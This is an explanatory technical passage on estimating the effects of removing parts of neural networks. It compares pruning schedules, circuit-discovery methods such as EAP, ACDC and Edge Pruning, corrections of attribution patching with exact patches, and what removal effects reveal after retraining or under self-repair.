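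The number of weights deleted in each round also matters. Keeping 4.4% of the weights after 14 equal rounds means deleting 6.8% of the original weights each time, so the last round deletes about 61% of those still there. Exponential rounds delete a constant share of the remaining weights, which is 20% for the same target. Laurent and colleagues needed roughly ten times as many equal rounds as exponential ones to preserve the training loss equally well. For VGG11, the advantage of exponential rounds disappeared when they used many rounds.

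Laurent and colleagues also penalize large jumps by adding ½λθₖ² to each weight's score, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, so a large weight needs a lower Taylor score to be deleted. The penalty addresses the error caused by each weight's jump to zero, which rescoring can't correct. If λ is very large, the method becomes magnitude pruning. The penalty helped more on the two photograph networks than on the small digit network. Laurent and colleagues suggest this is because VGG11 has 9.7 million weights and the digit network only 260,000, so each round in VGG11 is still a large step even with 140 rounds.

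### Scoring connections in the pruned network

SNIP, the method that prunes an untrained network, multiplies each weight by its gradient in the dense network. If 99% of the weights are about to go, that gradient may have little to do with the gradient in the network that remains. De Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Skeletonization*, proposed to score the connections in the pruned network instead. They look for the set of weights with the largest total of

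|weight × gradient in the network that contains only this set|.

De Jorge and colleagues call this criterion FORCE, for "foresight connection sensitivity". It is circular, because choosing the set requires the gradient, which can't be calculated until the set is chosen. They therefore prune gradually, in rounds that follow an exponential schedule, and recalculate the gradients in each round.

One of their two procedures repeats SNIP and removes weights permanently. The other, also called FORCE, sets weights to zero but keeps calculating their gradients, so a weight can be restored if it would now matter. In the backup example, if both components were removed in the same round, both slopes would rise to 1, and FORCE, unlike repeated SNIP, could restore one of the components.

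On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, networks trained after SNIP had deleted 99% of their weights reached 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Deleting weights at random gave about 75% or 82%, depending on the network. But SNIP had used a single batch of images, and averaging its scores over 300 batches, still in one round, raised the accuracy to almost 90%. Much of the failure therefore came from noisy gradients, and interactions between weights mattered less than they first appeared to. Rescoring had a clearer advantage with 99.9% of the weights deleted, where one-shot methods were again at chance and both gradual procedures exceeded 80%.

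For larger datasets, de Jorge and colleagues gave one-shot SNIP as many batches as the gradual methods used. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet after training. The unpruned networks reached 73.1% and 75.6%.

| Network and share deleted | Random | SNIP, one round | SNIP, repeated | FORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 90% | 64.2 | 68.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| VGG19, 95% | 56.6 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
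| ResNet-50, 90% | 64.6 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 64.9 |
| ResNet-50, 95% | 57.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 59.0 |

Rescoring helped in every row. On ResNet-50, though, even FORCE was less than two points better than deleting weights at random.

Repetition doesn't improve every score. De Jorge and colleagues also tried it with GraSP, a method that uses a Hessian-vector product to choose deletions that keep the gradient large. After a few rounds the networks could no longer be trained.

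### Predicted and actual changes in an atomistic model

Accuracy after training is an indirect test of whether the estimates are additive. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning*, compared the estimates directly with the actual changes. Their models predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. The researchers removed numbers in blocks that rotate together, which preserves the model's response to rotation. They scored each block with a first-order estimate of how much removing it would change the predicted energy.

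They removed 25%, 50% and 75% of the blocks at one point in the model, without retraining, and measured the energy of 500 arrangements. The one-shot estimate is the sum of the signed scores from the original model. They also removed blocks in steps of 6.25 percentage points, recalculating the scores at each step, and added up the estimates. The table gives the average size of the change in energy, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

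| Share removed | One-shot estimate | Actual change | Rescored estimate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.95 | 2.01 | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| 50% | 12.62 | 14.09 | 14.64 | 14.45 |
| 75% | 37.49 | 46.63 | 45.70 | 46.63 |

The one-shot estimate was 3% too small at the lowest ratio and 20% too small at the highest. Its correlation with the actual change across arrangements fell from 0.997 to 0.876. With rescoring, the estimate was within about 3% at every ratio. This suggests that most of the one-shot underestimate came from interactions between blocks, although the two procedures removed different blocks and so aren't strictly comparable.

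However, rescoring did not reduce the actual damage, which was larger at 25% and the same at 75%. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the one-shot method for their pruning experiments.

This differs from the result of Laurent and colleagues, whose pruned networks were much better with extra rounds. The metric may be part of the reason. Laurent and colleagues pruned trained networks using the training loss, whose average gradient is small at first, so the initial scores contained little information. Wang and colleagues used the predicted energy, which isn't at a minimum, and their initial scores were already good enough to choose which blocks to remove. Better estimates of the total damage don't help if the order of the components hardly changes. Wang and colleagues also pruned at only one point in the model, and less severely.

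### From pruning to circuits

EAP works like one-shot pruning. It scores each edge with all the others intact, but testing the circuit involves patching all the low-scoring edges at once. If two edges can each compensate for the loss of the other, both may score near zero and be removed, and the circuit then fails even though each score was accurate.

ACDC is closer to the remedy of removing a little and rescoring, except that it measures each effect exactly. Once it removes an edge, that edge stays patched while it tests the next one. In the backup example, removing *a* would have no effect, so ACDC would remove it. Removing *b* would then have an effect of 1, so ACDC would keep *b*. A researcher might conclude that *a* plays no part in the behaviour, although testing the edges in the opposite order would have kept *a* instead.

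ACDC accounts for some interactions between edges, because each test reflects the edges already removed. But no test accounts for later removals, and ACDC never restores an edge. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) goes too far in objecting that ACDC ignores these interactions. Small losses can also accumulate. If the threshold is a change of 0.001 in the KL divergence, ACDC would remove a thousand edges that each add 0.0009, for a total of 0.9. Because ACDC tests the edges one by one, its run time also grows with their number, and CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion weights, has 3.88 million edges.

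### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, the alternative that Bhaskar and colleagues propose, gives every edge a gate that blends the edge's clean value with its value on the contrasting prompt. One can derive attribution patching from the same gates by computing the gradient with respect to them once, with all gates at 1. Edge Pruning instead freezes the model's weights and trains the gates to minimise the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that forces most of them to close.

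With gates α and β on the two backup components, the slope of M with respect to α is 1 − β. This is zero at first, so the penalty starts to close both gates. As β falls, the slope for α rises and counteracts the penalty on α. Once random variation in training leaves one gate more open, the other closes completely. The result is one open gate, as with ACDC, but training can reopen a gate if it becomes important again.

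During training, each gate's value is drawn from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1. At the end, a threshold sets every gate to 0 or 1, which determines the circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues also needed a gate for each component's whole output, because with edge gates alone, training tended to stop while too many edges were still open. The method takes more memory than ordinary pruning. Each component can receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream.

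The comparison used GPT-2 small and 30 sentence patterns for the recipient task. Each method kept about 3.4% of the edges. The running time is for one GPU.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.66 | 43 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | 0.88 | 11.3 hours | not run | – |
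| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.22 | 49 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Bhaskar and colleagues give a divergence of 0.69 for choosing between the two names at random. By that standard, both the EAP and the ACDC circuits were poor. EAP didn't improve with 500 times as much data, so its error, unlike SNIP's on CIFAR-10, didn't come from noisy gradients. The table doesn't show how much of EAP's error comes from interactions and how much from misjudging single edges, because nobody tested a circuit chosen in one step from exact patching scores.

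Edge Pruning has an advantage in this test because it directly minimises the KL divergence. But its circuits also had the best task performance on held-out examples in all four tasks that Bhaskar and colleagues tried. The methods were much closer on two easier tasks, one with a single sentence pattern and one that only requires choosing a pronoun. On the task of giving a later year, EAP did better than ACDC when very few edges remained.

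Edge Pruning exactly recovered the correct circuits in two small transformers compiled from known programs. Bhaskar and colleagues then used 32 GPUs to apply it to CodeLlama-13B on logical expressions such as "(not False) and True". When the prompt contained instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges out of 3.87 million had an accuracy of 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit matched the full model's answer on only 90% of the prompts, so the two agreed less than their accuracies suggest.

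### Attribution first, then learned gates

EAP takes seconds and Edge Pruning takes most of an hour, so combining them is natural. HAP, introduced in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025), uses EAP with a generous threshold to discard the least promising edges, then trains gates only on the rest.

On the recipient task in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of the edges removed, HAP took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than Edge Pruning's 2,921. EAP took only four seconds. The KL divergences were almost identical for HAP (0.188) and Edge Pruning (0.190). The circuits' logit differences were 3.42 for HAP, 3.48 for Edge Pruning and 3.13 for EAP.

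Gu and colleagues attribute the gap between EAP and the other two methods to attention heads called S-inhibition heads. In a sentence where Dylan and Ryan go to a shop and Dylan gives away a popsicle, these heads stop later heads from copying the name "Dylan". Because they work together, each has a low individual score, and EAP left some of them out at high sparsity. HAP kept all four that the paper lists.

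This depends on the first stage keeping edges with low scores. An edge with a perfect backup has a score of exactly zero, so HAP could discard both edges of such a pair before any gate is trained. The S-inhibition heads must have had scores that were small but high enough to pass the generous threshold. Gu and colleagues did not optimise that threshold and tested only one task on one model, so it isn't clear how generous it has to be for other tasks or models.

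### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition tries to learn a network's parts instead of using the heads, neurons and edges that its designers defined. It writes the network's weights as a sum of components, trained so that as few as possible are necessary on any given input. Training therefore requires determining, for each input, which components can be removed together.

The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), estimates this from gradients. It ranks the components by a gradient attribution and chooses the *k* highest in one step, like one-shot pruning. It then adds these components up and trains the resulting partial network to give the same output as the original network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced APD, compares its use of gradients to Mozer and Smolensky's relevance score.

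Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the attributions with random ablations. They give three reasons for abandoning APD: gradient attributions are often inaccurate, every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and APD finds the right components only for a narrow range of settings, including *k*, which one usually can't know in advance. For the first, they cite earlier work, including Syed and colleagues' results for edges. Because the new method changes all three things together, its success doesn't show how much of APD's trouble came from the gradients.

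Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction in the activations and write another. For every piece and input, a small trained network predicts an importance *g* between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by a random number between *g* and 1 and trains the altered network to match the original network's output. A penalty pushes every *g* towards 0. A piece can keep a *g* of 0 only if the output stays nearly the same however much of the piece is present, even as many other pieces vary.

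If both backup components have a *g* of 0, each is multiplied by a random number that averages ½. The average value of M is then 1 − ½ × ½ = 0.75, so training exposes an error that the gradient at the clean values doesn't reveal. Raising one of the two importances to 1 restores M to 1. SPD still uses gradients to adjust the importances and the pieces, but it computes them in networks it has already partly ablated.

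Bushnaq and colleagues describe training as checking every combination of ablations with some probability. For large groups, that probability can be tiny. If 20 components could each do the same job alone, and all had a *g* of 0, M would fall on average by only (½)²⁰, or about one millionth, although removing all 20 would lower it by 1. Training could easily treat all of them as unimportant. The 2025 paper reports that SPD recovers the known mechanisms in several toy models, including two that APD could hardly decompose, but it leaves language models to future work.

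## Using a few exact measurements to check and correct estimates

Computing first-order scores for every component takes only three passes, so most researchers have enough compute left to run a few hundred exact patches. They then have to decide which components to patch and what to infer from the results about the components they don't patch.

### Checking the largest estimates, then bounding the rest

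Kramár and colleagues sort components by the absolute size of their AtP\* estimates and patch them exactly in that order, a step they call verification. The exact patch corrects any exaggerated estimate, so a false positive wastes only one forward pass. False negatives are harder to find. With 10,000 components and enough compute for 1,000 patches, verification never reaches an important component that AtP\* ranks 5,000th.

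To find out how large a missed effect could be, Kramár and colleagues set aside the top-ranked components and patch random subsets of the others:

1. Pick a prompt pair at random, and include each remaining component in the subset with a small probability *p* (they tried 1% and 3%).
2. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric.
3. Repeat this *m* times with new subsets.
4. For each component, take the average change in the runs that included it and subtract the average change in the runs that didn't.

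If effects simply add up, this difference is on average the component's exact effect, because the other components are equally likely to appear in both sets of runs. Welch's t-test then checks whether the true effect could be as large as some threshold θ. Suppose the difference for one component is 0.002, with a standard error of 0.001. An effect of 0.005 would be three standard errors away, so the test rules it out with more than 99% confidence. The bound for the whole pool is the smallest θ that the test can rule out for every component.

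The test assumes the measured changes are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found this mostly true on inspection, but note that resampling the data might be more reliable. They applied the procedure to components outside the top 1,024. On a single prompt pair, it detected the largest missed effect fairly early. On a set of many prompt pairs, there was no large missed effect, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. For that set, the procedure took far less computation than verifying 1,024 components on every pair.

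If effects add up on a single prompt pair, the standard error for each component is about √(ΣI²/m), where m is the number of runs and ΣI² is the sum of the squared effects of the other components in the pool. With 10,000 components that each have an effect of 0.001, a thousand runs give a standard error of about 0.003. After allowing for the largest chance difference among 10,000 components, the bound on a missed effect would be roughly 0.02, which rules out a large one with a tenth of the runs that exact patching would take. A single unverified component with an effect of 1 would make the standard error ten times as large, so it helps to remove the top-ranked components from the pool first.

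Opposite effects can cancel within a subset. If a run patches one component with an effect of +10 and another with an effect of −9.99, the metric barely changes. Over many runs this adds noise but no bias, because each run draws a new subset and the two components usually appear separately. Cancellation is a bigger problem for a related method that patches fixed blocks of components and then searches the blocks with the largest total effects first, because it searches a block containing both components last.

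Interactions between components, however, bias the random-subset estimate. Kramár and colleagues show that with pairwise interactions, the average difference equals the component's exact effect plus *p* times the sum of its interactions with the others. If a component has an effect of 0.5, its interactions add up to −10, and *p* is 3%, the estimate converges to 0.2. More runs would only increase confidence in a bound that is too low.

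### Correcting only the suspicious estimates

Zhang and Wang run attribution patching on all components, then add the second-order correction only to estimates whose reliability score is above a threshold. The score compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate. On the recipient task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

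They also limit the total error from leaving the other estimates uncorrected. For components patched separately, the omitted second-order terms add up to at most the threshold times the sum of the unflagged estimates' absolute values. If that sum is 5 and the threshold is 0.1, the omitted terms add up to at most 0.5, not counting third-order errors.

The 28% figure is hard to interpret because the reliability score already contains the second-order term, so anyone who has calculated a head's score can correct its estimate with one addition. Selecting which heads to correct saves computation only if the correction takes more work than the score, for example if one shared Hessian-vector product gives rough scores for all heads and only the flagged heads get the five-step correction.

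The score was also only a moderately good detector in Pythia-410M. Its AUC was 0.70, meaning that an estimate off by more than half had a higher score than a better estimate 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

Once a component is flagged, patching it exactly may be better than correcting its estimate. The GPT-2 head that attribution patching ranked 27th instead of 7th had a reliability score of 1.32, well above the threshold, but the correction recovered only about half of its exact effect. A single forward pass would have measured that effect exactly. Exact patches can also be faster than Hessian-vector products. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both on Qwen3-8B,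 a language model with 8 billion weights. An exact patch took 0.009 seconds and a Hessian-vector product took 0.13 seconds, about 15 times as long, although the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time.

### A shared error within one prompt

That paper, from October 2026, introduces Guided-AP, which uses exact patches to correct the estimates of components that nobody has patched. This is possible because many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. In the main experiment, the components were the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, with a budget of 256 exact patches:

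1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by absolute estimate, divide the list into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons exactly and find the median of their errors, where an error is the exact effect minus the estimate.
4. Use the remaining 192 patches on the neurons with the largest absolute estimates outside the sample.
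5. Keep the exact effects of the 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to the estimates of the other 14,080.

If five unpatched neurons have errors of 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and −0.01, adding the median error, 0.02, to each estimate reduces the total absolute error from 0.09 to 0.05. The median is the single shift that minimises this total, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. The median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

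Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with a baseline that used the same runtime to verify more of the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average absolute error by 17% on the recipient task, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the 256 largest estimates instead, the shift increased the error in eight of the nine combinations, and nearly doubled it on Gemma's recipient task.

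The table compares several methods on 30 prompts per task. Error is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect, and times are in seconds per layer. The HVP rows show the results of correcting the estimates for the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, without using the reliability score.

| Method | Recipient, error | Time | Factual, error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
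| Largest estimates verified | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| AtP\* with 256 verified | 1.29% | 3.5 | 1.72% | 2.7 |
| HVP, one step | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| HVP, five steps | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Every neuron patched exactly | 0% | 125 | 0% | 53 |

In this implementation, correcting 256 neurons with five-step HVP took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. Zhang and Wang developed the HVP correction and co-wrote this paper, so they had little reason to make it look slow.

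The errors were already small before any correction, and Guided-AP mostly improves the estimates of thousands of neurons that matter little. Both Guided-AP and plain verification found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Adding the same number to all unpatched estimates leaves their signed order unchanged, so the shift can't move up an important neuron with a low rank.

The time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. To bring the error below 1% on the recipient task, verification alone needed 2,416 patches and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, verification alone needed 32 patches and was faster than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP didn't bring the error below 1%.

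### Errors that recur across prompts

A component's error can also be similar from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues used this to correct estimates for attention heads in Qwen3-8B (1,152 heads) and Qwen2.5-7B (784 heads). For each task, they made 1,600 exact patches across 50 calibration prompts, choosing heads with large estimates. They then averaged each head's errors and added the result to its average estimate on 100 new prompts.

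On factual completion, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% for one model and 79% for the other, with no exact patches on the new prompts. Only 13–18% of the heads had any calibration measurements, and the others kept their original estimates. Using the 1,600 exact effects directly as averages gave 6 to 15 times the error across the tasks and models.

The correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52% on the recipient task with Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to selection bias, because they measured heads only on prompts where the estimates were large. If a head's error is +0.4 on those prompts and −0.1 on the rest, the measurements lead to a correction of +0.4 even if its average error across all prompts is close to zero.

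Guided-AP can also use the calibration errors to choose which heads to patch exactly on later prompts. The correction uses each head's average error, but this choice should depend on the errors that remain after correction. Suppose head A has errors of +0.5 and −0.5 on two prompts, while head B has an error of +0.2 on both. Adding B's average error of 0.2 to its estimates makes them exact. A's average error is 0, and no constant shift reduces its total error, so A should get the exact patches. Choosing by average signed error would select B instead and leave A's larger errors in place.

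Choosing what to patch therefore depends on the expected *size* of the error that remains after correction. Correcting an average, however, helps only if the correction has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large. For an average error of 0.2, adding 0.3 leaves an error of 0.1, but adding 0.5 or −0.1 increases it to 0.3.

On factual completion, the errors had consistent signs, so the correction worked very well. But the largest estimates already had the largest errors, and choosing heads by predicted error did 18–20% worse than choosing by estimate with a budget of 16 patches per prompt. On the recipient task with Qwen3-8B, choosing by predicted error did 12% better.

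These selection results assume that the computation used for calibration is spread over 10,000 prompts. For shorter analyses, Zhang and colleagues projected how many prompts it would take for calibration to save as much computation as it used. Where the methods helped, this took 527 to 2,744 prompts for correcting averages and 1,900 to 24,000 for choosing what to patch with the smallest budget. Both ranges include a variant that learns from Hessian-vector products instead of exact patches. For an analysis of 100 prompts, extra verification was always the better choice.

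### Shortening the list by pruning

The first filter doesn't have to be a gradient. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, used pruning to speed up path patching, an exact method that tests whether one attention head affects the output through particular later heads. Their Accelerated Path Patching has four steps:

1. Prune the heads with FLAP, an existing method that scores them from weights and activations without a backward pass.
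2. Prune the full set of heads again with a contrastive version that multiplies the size of the weights by the difference between clean and contrasting activations.
3. Combine the heads that survived either round.
4. Run path patching on the combined list.

Like attribution patching, the contrastive score includes the displacement, but it uses the size of the weights instead of the gradient. It can therefore keep a head whose activation changes a lot without affecting the answer. It also misses heads that behave the same way on both prompts but are necessary for the task, so Andersen and colleagues keep the ordinary FLAP selection too.

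In tests on four models and five tasks, pruning shortened the list by 56% on average, and the full procedure was 60–93% faster than running path patching on every head. The resulting circuits recovered about 70% of the model's logit difference on average, compared with 76% for circuits from full path patching. But the two sets of circuits often contained different heads. On average, the faster procedure found 52% to 78% of the heads in the full path patching circuits, depending on the task.

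Path patching never tests a head that pruning has removed. On the recipient task in GPT-2 Large, the combined list contained only 53% of the heads that full path patching had selected, so the final circuit could contain at most that share of them. Some of the missing heads may have been unnecessary, though. On the pronoun task with the same model, the accelerated method kept 23 heads and recovered 80% of the logit difference, while full path patching kept 73 heads and recovered 74%.

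### A procedure for a limited budget

These methods can be combined as follows:

1. Count the components. If there are only a few hundred heads, or enough time to patch everything, measure them all exactly.
2. Otherwise, calculate first-order estimates. Take neuron gradients after the activation function, and recompute the softmax for queries and keys.
3. Patch about 64 components drawn from across the range of estimates. If their errors mostly have the same sign, add the median error to the unpatched estimates.
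4. Use most of the remaining budget on the largest estimates, in order. If reliability scores are available, also patch some of the flagged components further down the list.
5. Patch random subsets of everything still untested, including components removed by an earlier pruning step, and report the resulting bound. Kramár and colleagues consider this optional if missing a component would do little harm.
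6. For an analysis of thousands of prompts, measure recurring errors on calibration prompts. Choose some of these measurements at random, so that they don't come only from large estimates.

The procedure would still miss two components that back each other up perfectly. Each has an exact effect of zero on its own, so both would fail verification. With *p* at 3%, a random subset contains both in about one run in a thousand, and if removing the pair changes the metric by 1, the estimate for each component averages 0.03.

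It could also miss a component that matters only on rare prompts, or one whose effects have opposite signs on different prompts, because the random-subset bound applies to the average effect. Errors measured when patching in one direction may also not apply in the other. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* ranked components noticeably less accurately on the recipient task when they inserted clean values into the contrasting run than when they did the reverse, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

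## What an accurate removal estimate does and does not show

The exact removal effect is the change caused by removal when the remaining weights stay fixed. Engineers usually retrain a network after pruning it, so this immediate change may matter little to them. Interpretability researchers don't retrain the model, but later layers respond to the removal, and the replacement value can have effects of its own. Even a perfect estimate of the removal effect may therefore not measure what a researcher wants to know.

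### Removal effects and performance after retraining

Retraining allows the remaining weights to compensate for a deleted one. Suppose deleting weight A would raise the loss by 0.5 and deleting weight B would raise it by 0.3. B should be deleted first if only the immediate loss matters. But if another weight has nearly the same effect as A, adjusting that weight after deleting A could reduce the increase to 0.095, as in the Optimal Brain Surgeon example. If no other weight can compensate for B, deleting A gives the lower loss after retraining.

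Laurent and colleagues retrained their pruned networks with the same settings and number of passes through the data as in the original training. The table shows how much pruning raised the validation error, in percentage points, before and after retraining. Each figure is the best result for that score, so the two figures in a cell may come from different pruning settings.

| Network | Squared size | OBD | First-order | Both terms |
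|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 72.1 / 2.4 | 64.9 / 2.0 | 16.4 / 1.9 | 15.2 / 1.9 |
| VGG11 | 56.2 / 0.2 | 18.8 / −0.1 | 5.9 / −0.3 | 5.9 / −0.1 |
| Residual network | 74.1 / 0.2 | 49.1 / 0.2 | 26.8 / 0.1 | 21.5 / 0.2 |

The four scores performed very differently before retraining, but almost equally well afterwards on the residual network. Across all runs, the rank correlation between the change in loss at pruning and the error after retraining was 0.67 for the digit network, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the residual network. For the last two networks, the gap in training loss between magnitude pruning and the two-term score disappeared after one pass through the training data. Laurent and colleagues also tried nine combinations of retraining settings. Some settings improved the final networks, but the correlation didn't rise.

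Part of the reason may be that there was little difference left to predict. The best results for VGG11 and the residual network differ by a few tenths of a point, and repeated runs with the same score varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points. The choice of weights still mattered. When Laurent and colleagues deleted the same share of weights at random, the digit network's error was 47% after retraining, and the other two networks could no longer learn at all.

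### A test with 37,000 models

In a larger study that reached a stronger conclusion, *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trained about 37,000 models to check whether a lower loss right after pruning leads to better performance after retraining. They define "oracle pruning" as deleting the *set* of weights whose removal raises the training loss least, whereas Molchanov and colleagues' oracle ranks components one at a time.

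Their smallest network, which recognises digits, has only ten filters or neurons per layer, so they could try all 252 ways of deleting half of one layer. For larger networks they deleted random sets of filters, usually half of each pruned layer. They then retrained each network and calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the loss before retraining and the final test accuracy. If a low loss before retraining predicts high final accuracy, this correlation should be clearly negative.

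In the digit network, the correlation was between −0.60 and −0.76 with a fifth of one layer deleted, and between −0.51 and −0.60 with half deleted. It weakened to −0.14 with half of three layers deleted at once. In the larger image networks, it was close to zero or had the wrong sign.

| Network and images | Correlation with final accuracy | Share of networks that ended up better than the one with the lowest loss |
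|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 25% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 71% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.19 | 37% |

The results in the last column are less discouraging than the correlations. On ResNet56, picking the network with the lowest loss still beat three quarters of the random choices, but on VGG19 this method was worse than picking at random.

Feng and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to the difficulty of modern tasks. As evidence, they report that the correlation also fell when they moved the small network to harder images, or made it deeper or wider, while still deleting half of its first layer.

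But the severity of the damage probably matters too. They also pruned ten versions of an image transformer that chooses among 1,000 categories. The pruned transformers had losses between 6.98 and 7.07, all slightly worse than the loss from assigning equal probability to every category, which is ln 1,000, or about 6.91. Small differences between networks this badly damaged are unlikely to predict much.

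Random sampling also limits what the larger experiments can show. The best of many random deletions may be far worse than the true oracle, which nobody can find in a network of that size. The results show that immediate loss is a poor guide for choosing among randomly pruned networks, but they provide less evidence about carefully pruned ones.

The first-order Taylor score predicted final accuracy no better than the loss did. In a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100, the correlation with final accuracy was 0.046 for the Taylor score of the removed filters and −0.006 for the size of the removed weights. Feng and colleagues interpret the signs as favouring magnitude pruning, but neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The loss also did not predict the final results when the same network was pruned in five rounds, with retraining after each. Its correlation with those results was between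 −0.12 and 0.10 at every round.

Accuracy after 10% of the usual retraining was much more informative and correlated strongly with accuracy after full retraining. This fits Laurent and colleagues' observation that the initial differences in loss disappear almost immediately.

Feng and colleagues also tested a 3.1-billion-weight model that answers questions about images, but this adds little because they compared only four pruned versions, which scored almost the same. The version with the lowest loss after pruning had the lowest reported average on five benchmarks, but the reported averages seem to be the sum of the five scores divided by four. Dividing by five gives averages between 61.0 and 61.4, compared with 61.7 for the unpruned model.

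### When nobody retrains the network

Feng and colleagues limit their conclusion to pruning followed by retraining. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, and some methods, such as SparseGPT (2023) and its 2026 successor ROSE, avoid it. The paper notes that such Taylor-based methods outperform magnitude pruning. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does, and minimises the error in each layer's output rather than the loss, so its advantage doesn't come only from a better ranking of the weights.

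Interpretability researchers measure the model right after removing a component, as in pruning without retraining, so the pruning results relevant to them are those measured before retraining. Magnitude pruning's reputation for being hard to beat depends on retraining. Before retraining, pruning by magnitude did more damage than pruning by any of the Taylor scores in all three of Laurent and colleagues' networks. A component's magnitude is therefore a poor substitute for its gradient if the model has to work immediately.

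Pruning results about the immediate change in the metric carry over to interpretability. For example, the gradient of the training loss can be almost zero after training, a gate in the wrong place can make an estimate useless, and rescoring after each small round of removals reduces errors from interactions. Comparisons of accuracy after training, such as those between SNIP, FORCE and random deletion, are much weaker evidence about circuits, because the remaining weights could learn to do the job in a new way, which an interpretability researcher has to rule out.

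### Later layers that compensate

Even with fixed weights, a model can partly make up for a missing component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. It also found that late MLP blocks reduce the score of the leading answer. Both effects appeared in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious explanation.

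The two kinds of compensation affect a first-order estimate differently. Suppose a head adds 4 to the right answer's logit, other parts add 6, and a late MLP block subtracts 30% of the total, leaving 7. Without the head, the block subtracts 30% of 6, leaving 4.2. The exact removal effect is −2.8, although the head added 4. The first-order score is also −2.8, because the block's response is linear and the gradient includes it.

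Now suppose there is no such block, but a backup head adds 3 once the first head's contribution falls below 1. The exact effect of removing the first head is −1. The first-order score is −4, because the gradient is taken in the normal run, where the backup is inactive. This score is badly wrong as an estimate of the removal effect, but it equals what the head contributes when the model runs normally. A more accurate estimate of the removal effect would rank the head lower, and so would be less useful to a researcher who wants to know where the answer normally comes from.

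Removing the head's output while holding all later layers at their normal values measures that contribution separately. This direct effect is −4 in both examples. Comparing it with the exact removal effect shows how much the later layers compensated. The direct effect describes the normal computation and the exact removal effect describes what the model can do without the head, so neither is more correct than the other.

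Edin and colleagues list backup heads and late MLP neurons as sources of self-repair, alongside normalisation and the redistribution of attention weights.

### Choosing the least harmful constant

An exact removal effect can also overstate an activation's importance, because the replacement value itself causes damage. Consider again the activation that is −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, where the next layer uses only its square. The square is always 1, so the model gets no information from the activation. But zero and mean ablation both change the square to 0, which may disrupt all later computation.

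*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), by Li and Janson, proposes choosing the constant that does the least damage:

effect = min over c of (average loss with the component fixed at c) − average normal loss.

In the example, the best constant is 1 or −1, and the effect is zero. The effect with the best constant can never be larger than the effect of zero or mean ablation, because zero and the mean are among the candidate constants. It measures how much performance the model loses when the component's output is fixed at the most useful constant instead of varying with the input.

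A first-order score can't find this constant. For a constant *c*, the average estimate is

average of g·(c − a) = c·(average of g) − average of g·a,

which is a straight line in *c* and has no minimum unless the average gradient is zero. Someone therefore has to search for *c* by running the ablated model, usually with gradient descent. Once they have found it, they can put it into the usual formula. The search takes extra computation for every component, or for every circuit if all the constants have to work together.

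Optimal ablation also keeps any information that is the same across the dataset. If the right answer were "Rome" on every prompt, a constant could supply it, and a component essential to the answer might appear useless.

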